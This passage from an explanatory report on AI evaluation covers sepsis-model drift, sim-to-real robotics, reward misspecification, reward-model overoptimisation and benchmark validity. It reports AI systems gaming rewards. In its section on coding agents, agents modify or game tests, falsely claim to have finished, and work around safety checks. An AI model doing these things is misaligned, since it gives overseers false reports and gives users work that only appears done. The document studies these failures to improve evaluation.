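When COVID-19 changed the mix of patients at 24 US hospitals, the share of patients with a sepsis alarm rose from 9% to 21% (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). Total alarms rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The remaining patients were probably sicker, so some of the extra alarms may have been right, but staff still had to deal with all of them.

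Epic released a second version in 2022. The company replaced the original formula with a combination of many small decision trees, trained the new model on a clinical definition of sepsis, and let each hospital retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems just after they adopted it. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

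| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alarms right at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version ran in the background on the same patients and did worse at all four sites, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. The improvement is real, but its cause is uncertain because Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the training data at the same time. Every site had retrained the model, so the study can't show how it performs without retraining.

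The sites differ enough that a hospital can't safely copy another's settings. If Michigan used MetroHealth's cutoff score of 35, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis on arrival, which is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a stay. The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining cases there means catching about 42% of the total.

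When the model caught a case, its alarm typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, depending on the site. The earlier warning could be valuable, but it isn't evidence that the model beats doctors. At that setting, the model missed 40% of cases, and at least 74% of its alarms were false. The study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

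Dutta and colleagues tested the second version, which the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham had trained on about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023. The hospitals ran it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.89 and did not decline in weekly checks. It did not fall when only predictions made before antibiotics or blood cultures were counted, but it dropped to 0.75 when only those made before the first lactate test were counted.

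For the same model and patients, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers used. A hospital that changes its definition therefore creates a concept shift even if its patients stay the same. The AUC for sepsis within eight hours was also higher in the emergency department (0.90) than in intensive care (0.76), where nearly everyone is very ill.

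*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports a similar difference within another hospital. There, 95.1% of the recorded variables had a statistically significant link to sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Part of that gap may come from differences in patient numbers, since weak links rarely reach significance in small groups.

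Less than six months of weekly checks can't rule out a slow decline. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* covers a longer period, with a model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 of the later patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had with patients from 2008 to 2010.

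### Robots trained in simulation

A robot trained in a simulator faces a distribution shift when it starts operating in the real world. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts walking with hammering a nail. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked "with no tweaks or changes". Walking is easier to transfer because, as the robotics executive Brian Machado puts it, "the floor doesn't do anything". Hammering is much harder because the simulator has to get all the forces between hand and hammer right.

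Developers can narrow the gap by training over many varied simulations, a method called domain randomisation. Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, such as friction, weight and the delay in the motors. Instead of maximising the expected return J(π, ξ) of a policy π at one best guess for ξ, training maximises its average over a range:

E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

A policy that depends on one exact value of friction no longer scores well, so training favours policies that work across the range.

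For example, suppose a robot holds a cup weighing 3 newtons between two fingers. If the friction coefficient is μ, each finger must press with a force of at least 3/(2μ) newtons. A policy trained at μ = 0.5 may learn to press with exactly 3 newtons. If the real value is 0.4, the required force is 3.75 newtons, so the cup slips. If training instead varies μ between 0.3 and 0.7 and penalizes drops heavily enough, the policy learns to press with 5 newtons, the force required at μ = 0.3, and holds the real cup.

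Widening the range of friction can make the robot grip too hard. If the range extends down to 0.1, a firm enough grip takes 15 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. A policy that can sense slipping may do better, because it can start gently and tighten its grip when necessary. But randomisation only varies what the designers put in the simulator. If the simulated cup is perfectly rigid, the robot won't learn that paper crumples, however widely the friction varies.

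Robots trained on real demonstrations also have trouble with changed settings. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine leading robot models could watch a video of a person doing a task and then do it themselves. In one task, the person makes tea with a tea bag. The robot may have the same objects in the same places, the same objects in new places, loose leaves instead of a bag, or only matcha powder, which it has to mix instead of steep.

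The models' performance was stable across the first three levels but fell sharply on the fourth. On tasks absent from training, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time. The training data included examples of all four levels, so the stable results are weak evidence that the models could handle a change nobody had planned for.

### Do people and large models cope better?

People also fail when conditions change. If a doctor moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have a disease to a clinic where 1% do, and keeps the same habits, the doctor will diagnose it too often. But a person may notice an odd case and ask a colleague or look for more information. Zhou and colleagues write that people adapt at once when they have to stir soup with chopsticks instead of a spoon. This is plausible, but their benchmark tested only robots.

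Developers can build a version of this caution into a system. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" instead of giving a prediction. A fair comparison would test both the system and the staff in the new setting, with a few odd cases mixed in among the ordinary ones, and count how many cases each questions and how many each gets wrong. If the staff also get worse in the new setting, using their results from the old one would exaggerate their advantage.

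Large pretrained models have learned from many kinds of data, so a change that is new to a small model may be familiar to them. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that this broad training mainly helps models adapt. Every model did badly on unseen tasks before any practice. After only ten paired demonstrations by a person and a robot, the models pretrained on the researchers' data improved greatly, and the gains were larger with more pretraining. A buyer may therefore need less local data for a large model, but will still need some.

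Lee argues that AI has changed law and sales less than programming and mathematics because people are hard to simulate. Lee doesn't test this with an experiment, and slow adoption or legal liability could also be part of the reason. If Lee is right, progress will stay uneven until developers find better ways to learn from real work.

### Before and after release

The sepsis studies suggest a procedure for any system whose conditions may change.

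1. Test at several sites and at later dates. The developer should train without one site's data, test there, and repeat this for each site. The buyer should look at the worst result as well as the average, because an average AUC of 0.87 across the four health systems would hide Michigan's 0.82.
2. Run the system silently at the buyer's own site. Staff work as usual while the system records its predictions, as at Mass General Brigham. This also keeps the alarms from influencing the outcomes used to judge them.
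3. Monitor inputs. Each month, someone can train a program to tell the latest cases from the training cases. If it does no better than chance, there is no detectable change in the inputs. The alarm rate is a simpler signal, and in the pandemic it more than doubled.
4. Monitor outcomes, including cases the system missed. This is slower, but it is the only way to detect a pure concept shift.
5. Decide before release what result will lead to retraining and what will lead to withdrawal, and who has the authority to switch the system off.

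Outcomes become harder to interpret once staff act on the alarms. If a doctor treats a flagged patient early and prevents sepsis, the correct alarm counts as false. An alarm can also prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis, and a doubtful alarm then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care. They kept the old version running in the background, which at least allowed them to compare the two on the same patients.

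The threshold for retraining has to allow for chance. Suppose a system raises 400 alarms a month and 20% are normally right. The standard error of the monthly percentage is √(0.2 × 0.8/400), or 2 percentage points. If the hospital retrains the system whenever the percentage falls below 16%, it has about a 24% chance of at least one needless retraining in a year. Requiring two such months in a row reduces that chance to less than 1%, but delays the response to a real decline by at least a month.

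Hospitals need a faster rule for withdrawing a system when conditions change suddenly, such as switching off the alarms if their number doubles within a week and nobody can explain why. During the pandemic, a widely used sepsis alert system had to be switched off because it could not adapt to the change in patients, according to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*. Switching a system off is only possible if staff can still do the work without it.

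Retraining usually requires recent cases with known outcomes. In the study of intensive care patients from 2017 to 2019, a model trained with a method that added 1,500 recent cases without outcomes to older data missed about as many sepsis cases as a model trained in the ordinary way on the older data alone. A retrained model may also have new faults, so it should go through its own silent run before it replaces the old one.

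## Checking that the trained objective matches the real goal

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the score as its reward. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. According to Dharna and colleagues, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

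The program achieved a superhuman score but was useless as a racer. The cause was reward misspecification, which means that a system can raise its training score without achieving what its designers wanted. A gap in training or a change in conditions cannot explain the result, because the program had practised on the same game it was playing. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the problem more generally by stating that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

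### Three ways for a score to go wrong

Often the real goal is too rare or too hard to measure for a system to learn from directly, so designers reward a proxy, something that usually goes along with the goal. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues trained programs to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, and rewarded them for damaging the health or shields of enemy units. Some units have shields that grow back. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the programs let these shields recover and then damaged them again, when they could have destroyed the units.

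For example, immediately destroying a unit with 100 points of health and 50 of shield earns 150 points. Removing its shield ten times before destroying it earns 10 × 50 + 100 = 600 points, so training favours the slower method, even though it gives the enemy more time to shoot back.

In other cases the goal is right but the scoring program is flawed. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write short programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. The evaluator compared some answers with a correct answer stored in memory. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, recalls that FunSearch found the stored answer and changed it to make it easier to match.

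A score can also leave out a constraint that everyone in the field takes for granted. A tokamak is an experimental fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The first learned controller to succeed on one kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils built for another purpose, and physicists feared that the strain would eventually break the machine. The reward measured plasma stability correctly but did not account for strain on the equipment. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it still succeeded.

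Someone who knows the job can tell which fault is present by watching a high-scoring attempt. If the score doesn't match what happened, the scoring program has a fault. If the score is accurate but the system hasn't done the job, the designers chose a poor proxy. If the system has done the job in an unacceptable way, a constraint is missing. Fixing one fault may not be enough. In StarCraft experiments without the reward for damage, the programs learned to leave the area where they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

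### Discoveries and exploits from one process

FunSearch also produced new mathematics. The cap set problem is to find the largest number of points that can be chosen from a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. FunSearch's results led to the largest improvement in 20 years to one of the problem's known bounds. It found these results the same way it found the stored answer, by trying many programs and keeping those that scored well.

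Dharna and colleagues argue that, in general, optimisation does not distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole. AlphaGo's Move 37 and the StarCraft shield trick both came from training that favoured whatever worked, whether or not a person would have done it. Designers could prevent many exploits by making a system act like people, but they would also lose the discoveries. They therefore need a way to check surprising results after the system produces them.

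The 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected are good evidence that all three faults occur in practice and that experienced researchers fail to foresee them. The cases cannot be used to estimate how often such faults occur, because they were chosen for being surprising.

### Why stronger optimisation makes it worse

Even an honest but inexact score exaggerates the quality of whatever it selects. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, the true advantage of an answer that scores x points above the mean is

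x × V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of true quality and W is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above the mean is really only about 2 points better. This is disappointing, but stricter selection still improves true quality.

Searching harder for a high score can lower true quality when the score has a serious flaw that ordinary answers rarely reveal, because a stronger search is more likely to find the flaw. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. A system that writes ten answers and keeps the top scorer will pick a worthless one about 1% of the time. This happens almost 10% of the time with 100 answers, 63% with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

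Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained a program to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon of the computer game NetHack. The program learned to score successes without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other creatures appear to change shape at random. When a nearby creature happened to look like the Oracle, the scoring program recorded a success. This gave the program a recorded success rate of 40% on a task where earlier methods had often failed. Earlier programs had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored the game better.

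### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers is better, then train a reward model to predict their choices. The chatbot can then learn from the reward model's scores, which are much cheaper to collect than human judgements. Researchers call it overoptimisation when training pushes those scores so high that people start to like the answers less. This once happened by accident at OpenAI, where a language model trained to write cheerful text began steering every story towards a wedding party.

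Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and used the large model's scores as the measure of the answers' true quality.

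They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the answers from those of the starting model, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n selection, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed

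R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n selection, and

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the true reward began to fall.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true reward under best-of-n selection peaks where a − 2bd = 0, which gives d = 2.5 and R = 1.25. The divergence at that point is d² = 6.25, which corresponds to selecting from about 1,400 answers.

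| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Choosing from ten answers achieves 72% of the possible gain, and choosing from a million is worse than choosing from 100. The proxy score keeps rising throughout the table, so a developer who looks only at that score would see steady progress.

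Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so values of d are not directly comparable between the two methods. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak.

The experiment leaves out part of the problem, because the large reward model only imitates human judgement. People may also choose answers that merely look good. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

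Some developers now train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for the true measure of quality.

Collecting more human comparisons raises the achievable true reward, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%. A curve based on log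 M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Both curves fitted much better than steady growth with M.

Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. A limit that worked for a project with many comparisons may therefore be too loose for one with few.

### Coding agents that game their tests

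A coding agent is a model that edits and runs programs to complete a task. Developers commonly train one by rewarding it when the finished program passes automated tests. The agent can sometimes pass without doing the task, for example by changing the tests.

It is hard to measure how often coding agents game their tests, because a program that passes by a trick gets the same result as one that does the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. It takes coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. One version has a single test that requires a wrong answer, and another has two tests that require different answers to the same question. The agents are told to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so every pass is a case of gaming.

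Other researchers set tasks that could be solved honestly and watched for shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use software tools, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Anthropic has also tested its own models on impossible coding problems, and the digest *Reward Hacking* gives the rates for Claude Mythos Preview from the company's *System Card* (2026).

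| Test | Model | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Large coding tasks, one wrong test | GPT-5 | 76% |
| Large coding tasks, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 54% |
| Tasks with software tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Tasks with software tools | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% |
| Machine learning with planted shortcuts | Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% |
| Machine learning with planted shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% |
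| Anthropic's impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% |
| Anthropic's impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |

Rates of gaming vary so much between tests that the rate on one is a poor predictor of the rate on another. This seems to be largely because the tests differ in difficulty. On tasks with one wrong test, GPT-5 gamed 2.9% of the small ones and 76% of the large ones. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tried to find an existing answer to hard programming tasks instead of working one out, but that such attempts were rare on easy tasks. An agent that behaves well on easy tasks may therefore behave differently on the hard tasks a company most wants help with.

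Short tests may also miss a model's use of shortcuts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten word games in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover a shortcut, but once they had found it, they were much more likely to use it again.

Some evidence suggests that gaming has become less common as models have improved, though not steadily. Mythos Preview gamed Anthropic's problems at a lower rate than any earlier Claude model. Zhong and colleagues found that newer Claude models gamed fewer tasks than an older one, but that among models from different companies, the more capable ones generally had higher rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished. It also reports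 that the model worked around safety checks to complete a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million.

### What the remedies cost

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. In the best-of-n example, choosing from 100 answers instead of 1,400 loses about 6% of the possible gain but needs only a fourteenth as many answers. Many developers instead penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect on true reward as stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on the training settings. Either way, the developer needs an independent estimate of true reward to know when to stop, and stopping too soon loses real skill.

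A held-out check can help estimate how much of a system's measured success comes from weaknesses in its reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a test program with known weaknesses to give the rewards, and a stricter one only to audit the results. If 70% of an agent's programs pass the first and 50% pass both, the 20% that pass only the first may have done so because of its weaknesses. This method requires building a second check and, as with any test set, keeping it out of training and design decisions.

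Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from agents cut gaming almost to zero but also lowered their scores on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them restored most of the lost performance. Agents could still game the tests in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer.

The effect of instructions on gaming varies widely. On small tasks with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and report any faulty test reduced gaming from 92% to 1%. On large tasks, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Giving the model a way to end the task and ask for human help then cut the rate to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt about the validity of results lowered the average rate by only about 6 percentage points. Developers therefore have to test each instruction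 on the model and tasks in question.

Using several measures works best when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 5% of gamed answers independently, both will miss only 0.25%. But real checks often share weaknesses. Samvelyan's team built a program to search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, with a second model judging the results. The search produced strange text that confused the judge as well, so it marked safe answers as unsafe. Similarly, combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, according to the title of a study that Aouad and colleagues cite.

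People can review a sample of the results. Suppose a coding agent passes the tests on 800 of 1,000 tasks, while engineers complete 75% of them properly. An expert examines a random 100 of the passing solutions and finds that the agent gamed the tests in 15. Its real success rate is then about 80% × 0.85 = 68%, which is lower than the engineers' rate. The 95% interval for the gamed share is roughly 8 to 22%, so the real success rate is between about 62 and 74%. At half an hour per solution, the review would take 50 hours.

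Reviewers can also make mistakes. In a 2017 experiment, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge solved the problem. AI reviewers are cheaper, but the ones Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of gaming on small tasks and only 42–65% on large ones.

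### When the score is good enough

Many useful goals do not need elaborate safeguards. In Go and Generals.io, the reward is the result of the game, so any legal win achieves the real goal. A proof that passes a sound checker also achieves its goal, however odd it looks, provided that it proves the intended statement. Dharna and colleagues attribute the successes they describe to goals like these and, in science, to strong checks on the results.

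A buyer can test whether a score matches the real goal by imagining the strangest way to get a perfect score. If the buyer would still be happy with the result, the score probably matches the goal. A call centre that rewards short calls fails this test, because hanging up on every customer would get the best score. The tokamak reward also fails if the imagined method is allowed to damage the machine.

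The developer won't think of every loophole, so they should also pay people to try to raise the score without doing the job, and run a search program with the same aim. If both fail after a serious effort, a system with similar resources is less likely to succeed, though a stronger one still might.

An imperfect proxy can still be good enough for its planned use. The reward model in the best-of-n example works well for choosing among 100 answers but poorly for a million. To check that a proxy is good enough, the developer can optimise somewhat harder than the product will and see whether the independent measure is still rising. The developer should repeat the check before using a more powerful model or a longer search.

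### Signs that the score has come apart from the goal

The clearest sign of a mismatch is a training score that keeps rising while an independent measure stalls or falls. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that rose for 1,302 training steps while the model's accuracy fell.

The independent measure needs enough cases to show whether the trained objective matches the real goal. Verma also reports a comparison in which the order of the results changed when the sample grew from 36 cases to 500.

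Another sign of a mismatch is that the system succeeds in a way an expert wouldn't. An experienced NetHack player would have wondered why a program looking for the Oracle never left the first level, and the physicists noticed immediately that the tokamak controller was using the wrong coils. Solutions much shorter or faster than an expert would expect also deserve a closer look, as does a sudden jump in success on a task that earlier systems had failed at.

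An unusual success may still be real, as AlphaGo's Move 37 was. Evaluators can find out by testing the result again where the system can't influence the scoring. For example, checking the points of a new cap set on another computer would confirm a real discovery and expose a program that had only altered the stored answer.

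## Checking that a benchmark result carries over to real work

A system can score well on a benchmark without cheating and still do the related job badly. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI agent scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work with typed computer commands, but fully completed only 24% of 152 tasks based on professionals' past projects. Such a gap can have several causes, and each needs its own check.

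### Questions the model has seen before

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet, and developers train large models on much of the internet, so a model may have seen the test questions in training. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model would answer 60% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. Its score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, and nobody can tell from that figure alone that memorisation added eight points.

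To check whether a model does as well on questions it hasn't seen, a tester can write new ones of the same kind and difficulty, keep them private and compare the scores. With 500 old and 500 new questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop of 8 points. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this kind, with more than a thousand new problems written to match a popular public set. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models showed little difference.

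A similar comparison in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of contamination. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 49.7% on 160 published tasks and 52.8% on 80 private ones. The margins of error were about 5 and 8 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. The published tasks were also too new to have spread far. Sun and colleagues try to prevent contamination by publishing only about 10% of their 1,490 tasks and regularly replacing the public ones.

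### Practising for the test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar questions, without ever seeing the ones in the benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a well-known plot of how long a task models can complete, measured by the time the task takes people. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lay in the range that mattered most, and that most of them were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems. Companies can buy training tasks of both kinds. With 14 tasks, each extra success raises the success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points.

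Practising for a benchmark is misleading only if it improves the score more than it improves real work. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt measured the effect of practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) by giving every model the same practice before the test. Newer models had outscored older ones trained with similar amounts of computing, but most of that advantage disappeared after all the models had practised.

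A buyer who can't retrain the models can use a private test of the same skill instead. The agent that scored 82% on Terminal-Bench completed 23.3% of the *Agents' Last Exam* tasks that run on the same kind of computer. Those tasks are also harder and longer, so practice explains at most part of the difference.

### Tasks chosen because they are easy to grade

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can grade. Sun and colleagues, for example, accept reproducing an existing game as a task, because a program can compare the copy with the original, but they reject designing a new game with monsters. This preference makes the grading reliable but leaves out design work, where much of the skill is deciding what to make. It also favours AI models, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with automatic checks.

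Suppose a program can grade 40% of the tasks in a job. A system gets 90% of those tasks right and 50% of the others, while staff get 80% of both kinds right. The system would beat the staff 90% to 80% on a benchmark made only of gradable tasks, but the staff would beat the system 80% to 66% across the whole job.

To check that a benchmark result carries over to real work, evaluators should choose the tasks before deciding how to grade them, and have experts judge whatever a program can't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' performance dropped substantially when METR scored their work holistically instead of with an algorithm.

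Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's time horizon plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

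The same month, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the estimate applies to more complex work.

### Scores that measure something else

A benchmark has construct validity if its score measures the skill in its name. The way evaluators count refusals can change what a score measures. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when another model answered the questions it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. The higher score measures the two models together. The lower one measures how often someone using Fable 5 alone would get a right answer, but it is a poor measure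 of how much science the model knows.

A broad label such as "business" can also cover several skills. The best model in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored about 88% on 615 questions about business cases. The models did worst on questions about identifying opportunities, averaging 70.9%. Building financial models in spreadsheets is harder still. The best agent passed only 15.8% of the 101 tasks in MBABench 2.0, according to results listed with Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. The first test gives partial credit for written answers, while the second requires a finished spreadsheet.

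A tester can check construct validity by measuring the same skill in two ways and seeing whether the results agree. The tester can also recalculate the score under another reasonable rule, such as giving no credit for partly correct work. *Messier* (2026), which combines agents' results from many benchmarks, found that changing the scoring rule can change the agents' measured performance. If a claim of superhuman performance holds under only one rule, the buyer needs a reason to prefer that rule.

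### Small errors in long tasks

Many jobs are long sequences of steps in which an early mistake spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody repairs mistakes, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

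A system that gets almost every step right may still fail most long tasks. Real mistakes are rarely independent, so the failure rate depends on how they are spread across tasks. Suppose a system gets 95% of steps right over many 20-step tasks, and one wrong step is enough to fail a task. If all its mistakes come from completely misunderstanding one task in 20, it finishes 95% of the tasks correctly. If it makes exactly one mistake in every task, it finishes none correctly.

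Error correction can help greatly. If the system repairs 80% of its mistakes before they do any harm, its 5% error rate per step falls to an effective 1%, and it completes 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. However, a system that revises its own work may also spoil correct steps. If it spoils 2% of them, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 97.1%, and the system completes only about 56% of the tasks. Correction also comes too late for some mistakes, such as an error in an email already sent to a client.

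Testers should therefore run whole tasks of different lengths instead of multiplying the scores for single steps. By the rule of three, showing a success rate of at least 99% this way takes about 300 tasks without a failure. METR's plot uses a success rate of 50%, and METR explains that measuring 99% would take many more tasks, which would also have to be very short.

### The Berkeley study of job tasks

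*Agents' Last Exam*, led by the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the broadest tests of whole tasks. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks, from 55 fields of computer-based work. Each AI agent received the files, a virtual computer with the necessary software and up to five hours. Programs graded most of the agents' results by comparing them with the experts'.

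| Model and agent program | Easiest tasks | Tasks from all 55 fields | Hardest tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| Grok 4.3 in Grok CLI | 9.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 6.6% |

The researchers classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the main problem was a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents often wrote their own scripts instead of using professional software, even though 34% of the public tasks were meant mainly for programs with a graphical interface.

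These scores are poor evidence of how the agents compare with people, because the results include no human baseline. The experts had finished their own projects, but another professional with the same files and only five hours might fail many of those projects. The twelve accountants averaged 37% on simplified tasks, which shows that qualified people can do badly under such conditions.

Scores have risen quickly since. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 38.2% of 147 public tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads a revised version with 45.9% of 122 tasks. The revised version seems easier, because Opus 5.5 scores 43.4% on it. Developers have also had time to practise on public tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to private ones.

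With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4%. If every task had three independent requirements and the model met each one 77.4% of the time, it would complete about 46% of the tasks. Most tasks probably have more than three requirements, so the model's failures must be concentrated in some tasks, which helps a buyer who can predict which ones.

Other tests of real work also give low results. Jones (October 2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of freelance projects. That figure is now old, but a test of much newer models had a similar outcome. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six of them on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models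 at the top of Epoch's index of AI capability.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

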